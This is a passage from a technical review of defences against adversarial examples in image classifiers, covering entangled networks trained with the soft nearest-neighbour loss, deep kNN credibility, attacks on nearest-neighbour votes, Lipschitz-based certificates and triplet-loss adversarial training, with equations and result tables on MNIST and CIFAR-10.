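They varied ε from 0.01 to 0.5 and plotted the average credibility of the predictions against their accuracy for each value. They considered it ideal for correct predictions to have a credibility of 100% and wrong ones 0%, which would put the points on the diagonal. Neither type of network reached this ideal, but credibility followed accuracy more closely for the entangled networks under both white-box and transferred attacks. The SVHN curves average two runs.

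The diagonal is a strange target for credibility. Credibility ranks the number of an image's neighbours with a different label against the same count for similar clean images, so the true label of a clean image scores about one half on average if there are no ties. Ties raise the average, which is probably why clean MNIST images had a mean credibility of 0.66 in Sitawarin and Wagner's test. The average would be near 100% only if nearly all the calibration images had the same count. A curve can therefore lie closer to the diagonal because clean images tie more often, even if results on adversarial images don't improve.

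A bigger problem is that averages don't determine how well a detector works. Suppose an attack leaves 40% accuracy and the mean credibility is 0.4, exactly on the diagonal. The correct predictions might all have credibility 1 and the wrong ones 0, so any threshold in between would catch every error. But every prediction might instead have credibility 0.4, and then no threshold could reject the errors without rejecting everything. Both cases give the same point on the plot. A defender would want to know what share of adversarial images passes a threshold that rejects, say, 5% of clean ones, but Frosst and colleagues don't report this.

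The range of ε also extends well beyond the usual limits. At 0.5 the attacked image can be a plain grey square, so low credibility on it shows little. The informative part of each curve is at low ε, where the images are still recognisable.

The transferred attacks test for gradient masking, which would make adversarial examples built on a substitute network fool the network more often than examples built from its own gradients. Frosst and colleagues say that their results rule out most common forms of masking. The test is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the transferred examples are strong, and the same paper also found that entangled networks make poor substitutes. A gradient-free search for adversarial examples would have been a better control.

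They explain the improved credibility with a t-SNE plot of first-layer features for real and adversarial Fashion-MNIST images. t-SNE lays points out in two dimensions and tries to keep points close together if they are close in the original space. The real and adversarial images overlap in the ordinary network, while the adversarial ones occupy a separate area in the entangled network. This fits the idea that odd inputs end up far from the training data. But t-SNE does not preserve larger distances faithfully, so a gap in the plot is a poor guide to how far apart the two groups are or how many images fall on the wrong side. Counting neighbours directly in the full feature space would have settled whether the groups are separated there.

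### Transfer between networks

Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, so an attacker can craft them on a substitute. Frosst and colleagues looked at why mixing the classes might interfere with this transfer. For two ordinary networks, they computed the gradients that an FGSM attack would follow to turn images into class 1, and plotted both sets together with t-SNE. The gradients formed shared clusters, so a direction that fools one network is likely to fool the other. The clusters did not match when both networks were entangled, or when one was entangled and the other ordinary.

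The accuracy results are consistent with the picture. On all three data sets, adversarial examples computed on an entangled network did noticeably less damage to an ordinary one. Frosst and colleagues also report that entangled networks were less affected by transferred attacks. They add that an attacker with access to an entangled network can still find adversarial examples by following its gradients.

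*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) found a similar pattern in networks that had not been trained to mix the classes. It attacked the features of three standard architectures and measured how well separated the classes were at each layer. VGG19 had the least separated features and was by far the worst source of transferable examples. DenseNet-121, whose features were generally the most separated, was a better source. The paper suggests that an attack generalises better when the target class occupies a clearly distinct region. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the three architectures differ in many ways besides separation.

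It helps a defender little if adversarial examples made on the entangled network transfer poorly to other networks, because an attacker who needs a substitute can train an ordinary one. Resistance to examples made on ordinary networks would help, and Frosst and colleagues have some evidence of it, but an attacker who obtains the entangled network's weights can make examples on it directly.

### Inputs from other data sets

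If mixing pushes unfamiliar inputs away from the training data, it should do so for harmless ones too. Frosst and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 photographs to networks trained on SVHN house numbers. In a t-SNE plot of the ordinary network's class scores, many of the photographs appeared among the digits, and the network confidently classified them as digits. In the entangled network's plot, all the photographs formed a separate cluster. They saw the same result when they trained on MNIST and tested on notMNIST, a set of typeface letters from A to J.

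These plots show the class scores, the only layer with no mixing term in the training objective. They may well reflect a change in the hidden layers, but they are indirect evidence about neighbours there. Deep kNN also had little room to improve here. Papernot and Frosst report that with ordinary training it already gave low credibility to all the notMNIST images, and consistently low credibility to CIFAR-10 images on a network trained on SVHN. The plots show the entangled network improving on the ordinary network's own confidence, a problem Deep kNN had largely solved without entangled training.

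More recent evidence goes against this part of the argument. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) studies neural collapse, the tendency of training to squeeze each class's features towards a single point. Its network has an encoder with loosely grouped features, followed by a projector with tightly collapsed ones. The projector was better at detecting images from other data sets, by 7.73% to 22.52%, and the encoder's features generalised better to new data, by 10.90% to 24.51%. Loose features helped with generalisation, as Frosst and colleagues would expect, but tight clusters were better for spotting outliers, the reverse of what they propose. The experiment used neither the soft loss nor an attacker, so it does not directly refute their proposal.

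### Mixing the classes with the triplet loss

If mixing the classes improves credibility, another loss that mixes them should too. Frosst and colleagues tested this on MNIST by maximising the triplet loss at each layer instead of the soft nearest-neighbour loss, then attacking with white-box FGSM. Credibility followed accuracy no better than before, and they remark that the effect even seemed to be the opposite.

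This is a small test, with one data set and one weak attack, but it counts against the simplest version of their account. They attribute the difference to the crowding that maximising the triplet loss causes, so on their reading the benefit comes at least partly from spreading the data out. Alternatively, the triplet network may have done badly because its features grew too large to be useful, since nothing caps the bonus for an unnormalised triplet loss. Fixing the length of the feature vectors in both networks would have distinguished between the two explanations.

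### An attacker who aims at the credibility score

None of the four attacks in the detection test was adaptive, since FGSM and BIM both target the network's output. Papernot and Frosst faulted Sitawarin and Wagner's attack on deep kNN for ignoring credibility. By the same standard, the experiments on entangled networks can't show that credibility remains reliable against an attacker who tries to raise it.

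*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) did try to raise the credibility of its adversarial examples, for deep kNN without the mixing bonus. It kept an altered MNIST image only if deep kNN misclassified it with a large share of neighbours from the target class. When about 98% of the neighbours had to come from that class, the credibility was at least 0.275 and the average change had an $\ell_2$ length of 3.39. When all of them had to, the credibility was 1 and the average length was 4.03. Changes of this size are easy to see and contain recognisable parts of the target digit. The paper concludes that credibility may be a good filter for $\ell_2$ attacks on MNIST, though a better attack could overturn this. The results are weaker evidence about $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 per pixel allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to 8.4.

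This is the best evidence in favour of credibility as a detector, and it may not carry over to entangled networks. An image can have a credibility of only 0.275 even when 98% of its neighbours share the predicted class, because the neighbours of a clean MNIST image tend to be almost all of one class. If mixing gives clean images more neighbours from other classes, the calibration images set a lower standard, and an attacker needs fewer neighbours of the target class to reach the same credibility. Examples of the wrong class also lie closer, relative to those of the right class, which gives the attacker nearer targets. An entangled network could still be harder to attack if its features moved less for a given change in the pixels, but the objective does not encourage that. A fairly easy test would be to run the same attack on an entangled and an ordinary network and compare the sizes of the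 pixel changes at equal credibility.

### Later uses and tests

No independent replication of the accuracy, credibility or transfer results seems to have appeared, including in 2025 and 2026. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020), Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also used the loss to help owners prove that someone had copied their network. The owner trains the network to give a surprising answer to images with a secret mark, such as a small white square in the corner, and later checks whether a suspect network gives the same answer. Ordinary training tends to handle the marked images with separate neurons, so a thief who queries the network only with normal images copies its normal behaviour but not its response to the mark.

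Jia and colleagues maximised the soft loss between marked images and normal images of the target class, so that both activated the same neurons. Stolen copies then reproduced the owner's chosen answer on more than 38% of marked images on average, compared with less than 10% at best for the earlier method. Accuracy fell by less than 0.81 points on average. So maximising the loss can make a network handle two groups of inputs with shared features, with effects that an outsider can measure. But the two groups were marked and normal images, and Jia and colleagues didn't test whether mixing the ordinary classes makes adversarial examples easier to detect.

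*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) comes closest to an independent test of the mixing term. Its defence runs a kNN classifier on one hidden layer of an MNIST network. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the neighbour search directly and tried both positive and negative weights on the soft loss. They reported only the best setting, which used a positive weight to separate the classes.

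## Nearest-neighbour search on separated, unsupervised and adversarially trained features

Sitawarin and Wagner compared the soft nearest-neighbour loss with six other ways of training a network. They applied the same kNN classifier, with k = 75, to the MNIST features from each network's third convolutional layer. All seven networks had the architecture that Papernot and McDaniel used for deep kNN.

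Four of the training methods use class labels:

- cross-entropy alone;
- cross-entropy plus the soft nearest-neighbour loss, with a weight of 1, which separates the classes;
- input mixup, which trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion;
- manifold mixup, which also blends the features in the hidden layers.

The other three don't:

- an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it;
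- a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns each image into a range of possible codes instead of a single one;
- rotation prediction, in which the network guesses whether someone has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

The attack is adaptive, a simplified version of the one that Sitawarin and Wagner had built against deep kNN. It picks a nearby group of 100 training images $x_i$ from a wrong class and looks for a pixel change $\delta$ that moves the test image's features towards theirs:

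$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{100} \|f(x_i) - f(x+\delta)\|_2^2 + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Unlike the vote, this sum varies smoothly with the pixels, so the attack can use gradient descent on it. The constant $c$ determines how heavily large changes are penalised. The attack tries ten values of $c$ to find the smallest change that alters the vote.

| Features | kNN accuracy | Mean $\ell_2$ change that fools kNN | kNN accuracy within $\ell_2$ = 2 | Mean change that fools the network's own output |
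|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.70% | 2.11 | 50.1% | 1.47 |
| Soft nearest-neighbour, separating | 99.40% | 1.71 | 26.6% | 1.25 |
| Input mixup | 98.12% | 2.07 | 50.1% | 0.61 |
| Manifold mixup | 98.38% | 2.23 | 52.7% | 0.97 |
| Autoencoder | 95.09% | 3.07 | 74.5% | – |
| VAE | 96.80% | 2.09 | 48.8% | – |
| Rotation prediction | 91.29% | 2.22 | 48.3% | – |
| Raw pixels, no network | 94.57% | 3.14 | 76.8% | – |

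Separating the classes with the soft nearest-neighbour loss gave the most accurate vote, with 60 errors in 10,000 images compared with 130 for cross-entropy alone, but that vote was also the easiest to fool. Sitawarin and Wagner found no better weight of either sign for the loss, so mixing the classes presumably did no better in their network, though they give no figures for it.

The ranking depends somewhat on the limit. At an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, the soft-loss features kept 85.6% accuracy, below cross-entropy (91.0%) but above input mixup, the VAE and rotation prediction. Cross-entropy also beat the autoencoder (88.6%) at that limit, because the autoencoder's features misclassify more unperturbed images. The autoencoder's advantage appears only at larger limits.

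In the table, a neighbour vote also appears more robust than the same network's own output in all four cases where both figures exist, but the figures come from different attacks. The last column uses the Carlini–Wagner attack on the class scores, and the others use the attack on the vote. If the attack on the vote is weaker, that alone could explain the pattern. The comparison between the soft loss and cross-entropy is safer, because their order is the same under both attacks.

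### Tight clusters and sensitive features

Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that a network trained to cluster its classes becomes very sensitive to small changes in the input. They checked this with two measurements on the first thousand test images.

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. The dimension is 2 if doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by four, and 3 if it multiplies it by eight. Tightly clustered data tend to have a low LID. According to a result by Amsaleg and colleagues, as LID grows without limit, the change needed to turn a point's k-th neighbour into its nearest one shrinks to zero, so a low LID should be good for robustness.

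The Jacobian norm measures sensitivity. It is the largest factor by which the features stretch a very small change to a given image.

| Features | LID | Jacobian norm | Mean $\ell_2$ change that fools kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 12.87 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Cross-entropy | 8.51 | 26.24 | 2.11 |
| Soft nearest-neighbour, separating | 7.00 | 37.83 | 1.71 |
| VAE | 9.38 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| Autoencoder | 14.48 | 1.47 | 3.07 |
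| Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ | 6.58 | 9.45 | about 2.0 |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_2$ | 6.47 | 1.76 | 3.04 |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder, $\ell_2$ | 9.74 | 0.29 | 3.02 |

The soft loss tightened the clusters, lowering LID from 8.51 to 7.00, but the Jacobian norm rose from 26.2 to 37.8. On this account, an attacker has to move the features further, but each pixel change also moves them further, and the second effect is larger.

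Tight clusters aren't harmful in themselves, though. The network with $\ell_2$ adversarial training has the lowest LID, below even the soft-loss network's, yet it is among the hardest to fool and has a Jacobian norm of only 1.76. LID alone predicts robustness poorly in this table. Among the features without adversarial training, those with a higher LID tend to be more robust, the reverse of what the theory suggests.

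The Jacobian norm has a weakness too, because scaling up the features raises it without changing any neighbours. This may be why the two autoencoders have norms of 1.47 and 0.29 but are fooled by changes of almost the same size. An increase from 26.2 to 37.8 would be harmless if the distances between classes had also grown by 44%. If robustness were proportional to the feature margin divided by the Jacobian norm, the figures for the soft loss would imply that the margin grew by only about 17%. Sitawarin and Wagner don't report the margins of these networks, so this is a guess. They call the two measurements a sanity check, far from an accurate measure of robustness.

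Still, the soft nearest-neighbour loss does not penalise sensitivity to pixel changes. It depends only on the features of the unperturbed training images and, when minimised over temperature, is unaffected by the scale of those features.

### Adversarially trained features

Adversarial training does have such a term. Sitawarin and Wagner adversarially trained three of the networks with their original objectives, so the autoencoder and the rotation network still saw no class labels. They then ran kNN on the features as before.

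| Features, with $\ell_2$ adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Mean $\ell_2$ change that fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, network's own output | 94.70% | 2.91 |
| Cross-entropy, kNN | 97.26% | 3.04 |
| Rotation prediction, kNN | 97.16% | 3.00 |
| Autoencoder, kNN | 96.41% | 3.02 |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it raised the accuracy of the vote from 91.29% to 97.16% on the rotation network and from 95.09% to 96.41% on the autoencoder. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that robust features are more likely to be shared by images of the same class, so these images are closer together even without labels. The drop in the autoencoder's LID from 14.48 to 9.74 is consistent with this. They also suspect that the ordinary rotation network relied on trivial clues, since it predicted the rotation with 99.29% accuracy even though some digits look much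 the same upside down.

A kNN classifier on the features of the adversarially trained cross-entropy network was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the network's own output. The proposed explanation is that a network whose output must change only slightly when pixels change can't easily give very different scores to two similar images from different classes. A neighbour vote can still label them differently, because a small difference in distance is enough.

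The network with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training at first looked extremely robust, because the gradient attack had difficulty finding any adversarial examples for it. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected gradient masking and tried the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. On the first hundred test images, it found changes with a mean length of about 2.0, much smaller than those from the gradient attack. The network had therefore looked robust mostly because the gradient attack failed. Its Jacobian norm of 9.45, over five times that of the $\ell_2$ version, had also suggested that it was less robust than it looked.

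The same check was run on two other models. On the plain autoencoder, the gradient attack did better than the boundary attack. On the network with $\ell_2$ adversarial training, the two were about equal on average. This probably means that each attack found the smaller change on some images, so taking the smaller of the two for every image would lower the 3.04 a little.

### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour votes on the unsupervised features were too inaccurate to be worth testing, so Sitawarin and Wagner compared only an ordinary 20-layer residual network with an adversarially trained version of it.

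| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean $\ell_2$ change that fools it | Accuracy within 0.5 | Accuracy within 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, own output | 92.99% | 0.21 | 3.3% | 0.06% |
| Ordinary, kNN | 93.01% | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Adversarially trained, own output | 80.45% | 1.24 | 68.5% | 27.1% |
| Adversarially trained, kNN | 79.45% | 2.30 | 74.5% | 51.5% |

The neighbour vote made the ordinary network slightly worse and seemed to help the adversarially trained one a lot. The paper calls the first result unexpected and doesn't explain it. It may be because the network's last layer ignores many directions in which its features can move, while Euclidean distance counts all of them, giving an attacker more ways to change which neighbours are found.

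The adversarially trained network gains most at large limits. The gain is six percentage points at the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 and 24 points at 1.5.

The finding that kNN harmed the ordinary network's robustness is also more trustworthy than the finding that it nearly doubled the other network's. The attack on the ordinary network's vote found changes averaging 0.14, so the vote is that fragile. The second finding depends on whether the attack came close to the smallest changes that exist, and the boundary-attack checks were all on MNIST.

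### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Every image has a smallest change that alters its label. If an attack finds a change of length 2 that works, the smallest one has length 2 or less, possibly far less. The mean change in the tables is therefore an upper bound on the mean smallest change. A model can have a higher mean because it is harder to fool or because the attack works badly on it.

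Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the exact minimum perturbation for a vote of 75 neighbours, since the number of possible sets of winning neighbours grows exponentially with k. It is feasible with k = 1 on raw pixels. For that case, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) compares the exact minimum on MNIST 3s and 5s with the results of the pair's earlier attack and a new, stronger one. The exact minimum averaged 2.48 and took about 30 hours to compute. The earlier attack took a minute and averaged 3.43, 39% too high. The stronger one took five minutes and averaged 2.75, 11% too high.

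The earlier attack chose its target images once, at the start. The stronger attack chooses again as the image moves. It also pushes the features away from the nearest examples of the right class, and it restarts from several training images of wrong classes in case the first attempt gets stuck. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* used it to retest kNN on the last convolutional layer, this time with k = 5 and 100 test images:

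| MNIST classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean change, earlier attack | Mean change, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, own output | 98.78% | – | 1.40 (Carlini–Wagner) |
| Ordinary network, kNN | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Adversarially trained, own output | 96.47% | – | 2.83 (Carlini–Wagner) |
| Adversarially trained, kNN | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Raw pixels, kNN | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 |

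Most of the benefit that kNN has on ordinary features disappears. On adversarially trained features, the network's own output is instead harder to fool than the kNN vote, although the vote is still 2.2 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

The figure for raw pixels fell by a third in the retest. The autoencoder's 3.07 came from the same weak attack as the original raw-pixel figure and was close to it, so it would probably fall by a similar amount. The retest didn't include the autoencoder, the soft loss or CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 improvement from 1.24 to 2.30 is not established.

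### A guaranteed safe distance

A lower bound requires a proof that no input change below some length can alter the label. For a 1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier, this proof is short and uses two quantities. The feature margin $m$ is the distance in feature space to the nearest wrong-class example minus the distance to the nearest right-class example. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner proved the case $L = 1$, and Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022) proved the general case in *RetrievalGuard*.

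Take a correctly classified image $x$ with features $f(x)$. Let $z^+$ be its nearest right-class training example and $z^-$ any wrong-class one. An attacker adds a change $\delta$, which moves the features by at most $L\|\delta\|$. By the triangle inequality, the right-class example can't have become more distant than

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(z^+)\| \le \|f(x) - f(z^+)\| + L\|\delta\|$$

and the wrong-class example can't have come closer than

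$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(z^-)\| \ge \|f(x) - f(z^-)\| - L\|\delta\|$$

Before the attack, the wrong-class example was further away by at least $m$. Subtracting the first line from the second shows that it is still further away by at least $m - 2L\|\delta\|$. This is positive, and the label therefore can't change, as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{2L}$$

The 2 is there because the attacker can move away from the right example and towards the wrong one at the same time.

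*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends the argument to larger k by replacing $m$ with the gap between the distances to the k-th and the next neighbour. This guarantees that the whole set of neighbours stays the same, but with 75 neighbours out of 60,000 images the gap is usually tiny. A less demanding version guarantees only that the majority class stays the same. With k = 75, the right class wins whenever its 38th closest example is nearer than the 38th closest wrong-class example. A perturbation $\delta$ changes each of these two distances by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so the right class still wins if $\|\delta\|$ is less than half the gap between them, divided by $L$.

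The bound explains how better separation can make a classifier easier to fool. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, with one training example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1. On the raw inputs, 1-NN puts the boundary at 0.5. A feature that is 0 for inputs up to 0.1, rises linearly to 10 at 0.2 and stays at 10 after that puts the two examples ten times as far apart. But the feature reaches 5, halfway between them, at an input of 0.15, so an attacker who starts from A has to move the input only 0.15 instead of 0.5.

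| Feature | Distance between A and B | $L$ | Guaranteed safe distance at A | Actual safe distance at A | Actual safe distance at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten times the input | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jump between 0.1 and 0.2 | 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Multiplying the input by ten changes nothing, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant grow by the same factor. The jump multiplies the margin by 10 and the Lipschitz constant by 100. B becomes safer, but A becomes less safe. The guarantee of 0.05 is lower than the actual 0.15 because $L$ is the feature's steepest slope, and the first 0.1 of the attacker's path is flat.

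The flat part also shows that an average Jacobian norm can miss a nearby jump. At A the feature doesn't respond to small changes, so its Jacobian norm is 0, even though the dangerous jump is only 0.1 away. A guarantee requires $L$ to hold everywhere the attacker might move the input.

The bound also limits the guarantee that any training method can obtain from it. The network can't place a wrong-class example further away in feature space than $L$ times its pixel distance, so $m/(2L)$ can't exceed half the pixel distance to the nearest wrong-class training image. Suppose an image's nearest right-class neighbour is at a pixel distance of 5 and its nearest wrong-class neighbour is at 7. On raw pixels the guarantee is (7 − 5)/2 = 1. An ideal network with $L = 1$ would map the right-class neighbour to the same point as the image and keep the wrong-class one at 7, for a guarantee of 3.5. Separating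 the classes could therefore raise the guarantee a great deal if training did it without stretching distances.

### Certified results on MNIST, layer by layer

Sitawarin and Wagner tried to train such features. They built an autoencoder whose encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and trained it to reconstruct images while keeping different classes apart in the bottleneck, its most compressed layer:

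$$\|g(x) - x\|_2^2 \; - \; \min\Big\{\min_{\hat{x} \in B_x} \|f_b(x) - f_b(\hat{x})\|_2^2,\; \tau\Big\}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the reconstruction, $f_b$ gives the bottleneck features, and $B_x$ contains the images in the batch with a different label from $x$. The second term rewards distance from the closest image in $B_x$, up to a threshold $\tau$. With the Lipschitz constant fixed, the network can't increase this distance just by scaling up its features.

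They then computed $m/2$ for every test image, using 1-NN on each layer in turn.

| Layer | Clean accuracy | Average guarantee ($\ell_2$) | Share of images certified at 0.5 | Share certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.83% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First | 97.01% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second | 97.23% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third | 97.45% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Bottleneck | 97.52% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.01% |

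Accuracy rises slightly with depth, but the guarantee falls by more than half. The best guarantee comes from raw pixels, and the worst comes from the bottleneck, the only layer explicitly trained to separate the classes. Sitawarin and Wagner explain that their encoder never stretches distances but often shrinks them, so wrong-class examples come closer at every layer. They conclude that the method needs networks that preserve distances better.

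The true safe distances are larger than these guarantees. Attacks on the first-layer classifier made a mean change of 1.82, about twice the average guarantee of 0.86, and the true mean safe distance is between the two.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, computed the exact smallest change to the raw pixels that alters a 1-NN prediction on MNIST. They found that 72.6% of test images stay correctly classified under every change of length 1, whereas the simple bound certified only 40.6% for what should be nearly the same classifier. At length 0.5, the shares are 88.8% and 81.0%.

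All these guarantees are for $\ell_2$ changes. On MNIST, an $\ell_2$ guarantee of 1 covers $\ell_\infty$ attacks only up to 0.036, far below the usual limit of 0.3.

### Learning a distance with a certificate

The effect of separation on robustness is easiest to measure when the features are a linear function of the pixels, $f(x) = Ax$, as in neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), the forerunner of the soft loss. The boundary between one right-class example $x^+$ and one wrong-class example $x^-$ is then a flat surface, and the distance from $x$ to it in pixel space has an exact formula:

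$$\frac{\|Ax - Ax^-\|^2 - \|Ax - Ax^+\|^2}{2\,\|A^{\top}A\,(x^+ - x^-)\|}$$

The numerator is much like the quantity that a triplet loss is designed to increase. The denominator accounts for how strongly the features respond to the pixels. Doubling $A$ multiplies both by four, so the ratio stays the same and training can't improve it by scaling up the features.

With $A$ equal to the identity, the formula also shows when the simple bound is smaller than the exact distance. If $x$ is at (0, 0), the right-class example at (3, 0) and the wrong-class one at (0, 4), the simple bound is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5, while the exact distance is (16 − 9)/(2 × 5) = 0.7. The two agree only when $x$ lies on the line segment between the examples, where moving away from one means moving directly towards the other.

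Wang and colleagues' method, ARML, trains $A$ to increase this distance for sampled pairs of nearby right-class and wrong-class examples. They compared it with plain Euclidean distance, NCA and large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), which pulls each point's same-class neighbours closer and pushes other classes beyond a fixed margin. The table gives the exact share of MNIST test images that 1-NN misclassifies under some change of the stated length, so the results don't depend on how good an attack is.

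| Distance used by 1-NN | Error on clean images | Error at 0.5 | Error at 1 | Error at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% | 52.1% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% | 83.9% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% | 45.5% |

NCA makes fewer errors than Euclidean distance on clean images but many more under attack. The soft loss showed the same trade-off in a deep network, and here a weak search can't explain it. ARML does slightly better than NCA on clean images and is also more robust than Euclidean distance, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, at least for linear features. But ARML improves only modestly on no training.

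NCA does not always make nearest-neighbour classification less robust than Euclidean distance does. On Splice, one of the six data sets tested, Euclidean distance misclassifies 32.0% of clean examples. NCA reduces this to 13.0% and is more robust at every radius tested. When raw distances predict class poorly, the benefit of separating the classes can outweigh the harm from added sensitivity.

With 11 neighbours instead of one, Wang and colleagues could not compute the error exactly, so they bounded it from below with a boundary attack and from above with a certificate. For perturbations of length 1 on MNIST, the error is between 7.7% and 27.6% for ARML, 10.4% and 36.0% for Euclidean distance, and 12.0% and 52.8% for NCA. These ranges are in the expected order but overlap too much to prove that the errors are.

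Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*, derived the same distance and added a penalty to LMNN whenever it falls below a target. They argue, much as the jump example suggests, that a wide margin in feature space doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the input. On a small subset of MNIST, the penalty raised the average distance to the boundary from 0.153 to 0.223, and accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%. Judging by their noise levels, they scaled the images differently from Wang and colleagues, so the distances aren't comparable. A variant of LMNN with a regulariser that favours simpler matrices reached an average distance of 0.222 without the penalty and only 0.226 with it, so much of the benefit may come from constraining the matrix in any sensible way. They tested robustness with random noise, which is a far weaker test than an adversarial attack.

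### Certificates for deep features

Neural networks can separate classes that no linear map can, but their Lipschitz constants are hard to control. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in guarantees, points out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. However, it is hard to know the constant and to make the resulting guarantees large enough to be useful.

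Wu and colleagues obtain a known constant by averaging. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and use the mean of the resulting features, which changes smoothly even if the original network doesn't. If no feature vector is longer than $F$, and $m$ is the margin between the averaged features, the guaranteed $\ell_2$ distance for 1-NN is

$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{8F}\Big)$$

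where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This works with any network, including one trained with a triplet or soft nearest-neighbour loss. In practice the average comes from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

The formula limits how much separation can help. Two vectors of length at most $F$ can't be more than $2F$ apart, so $m$ is at most $2F$ and $r$ is at most $1.35\sigma$, even with perfect separation. To guarantee an $r$ of 0.5, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 0.37 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. The features would have to remain informative under that much noise, which is difficult for photographs.

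The alternative is to constrain the network during training. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) add random noise to training images and penalise the network when the features move by more than $L$ times the size of the noise. Their classifier compares an image with a few learned reference points, called prototypes, instead of with every training example. If the label cannot change within a distance $\varepsilon$ in feature space, it cannot change within $\varepsilon/L$ in pixel space, provided that the Lipschitz limit $L$ holds around the image.

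On MNIST, this combination kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.20, while all the models without the Lipschitz penalty collapsed. Khan and colleagues call the result empirical because sampling random noise doesn't prove that the Lipschitz limit holds. Random noise is also a lenient test. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in that many dimensions a random change typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any particular direction. Training may therefore rarely sample the direction in which the features stretch most, which is the one an attacker will look for.

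## Triplet loss with adversarial anchors

Adversarial training uses a gradient attack instead of random noise, but its loss depends only on the class scores, not on the distances between features. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduces Triplet Loss Adversarial training (TLA), which adds a triplet loss on those distances, measured in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

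### Where attacks move the features

Mao and colleagues first checked where PGD moves CIFAR-10 images in that layer. In a t-SNE plot of an ordinary network, truck images that PGD had altered and the network misclassified as birds lay in the middle of the real bird images. In an adversarially trained network, some lay apart, but most were still among the birds. After training with TLA, most lay at the edge of the bird images.

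Since t-SNE distorts distances, their measurements in the full feature space are more informative. For each class, they took the adversarial images that the network wrongly assigned to it and computed their mean distance from the class's real images. They then divided this by the mean distance among the real images. At a ratio of 1, the adversarial images are, on average, as close to the wrong class as its own members are to one another.

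On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ratio was 1.05 after adversarial training and 1.09 after TLA, a much smaller difference than it looks in the plots. On MNIST at 0.3, the ratio rose from 1.31 to 1.85. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, it stayed at 0.99.

A similar ratio compares adversarial images with real images of their own class, so here lower is better. On CIFAR-10 it was 3.60 for the ordinary network, 1.34 after adversarial training and 1.19 after TLA. Adversarial training alone therefore keeps adversarial images fairly close to their own class, and the triplet loss brings them a little closer.

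### The objective

For each training image $x_a$ with label $y$, PGD produces an adversarial version $x'_a$, which serves as the anchor. The positive $x_p$ is another, unaltered image of the same class, and the negative $x_n$ is an unaltered image of a different class. Training minimises the sum, over all images, of

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'_a), y\big) + \lambda_1 \max\big(0,\; D(x'_a, x_p) - D(x'_a, x_n) + m\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\|h(x'_a)\| + \|h(x_p)\| + \|h(x_n)\|\big)$$

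where $f$ gives the class scores and $h$ the penultimate features. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The middle term is the triplet loss, with the distance

$$D(u, v) = 1 - \frac{|h(u) \cdot h(v)|}{\|h(u)\|\,\|h(v)\|}$$

This is a form of cosine distance, 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. $D$ does not depend on length, so the last term keeps the vectors short.

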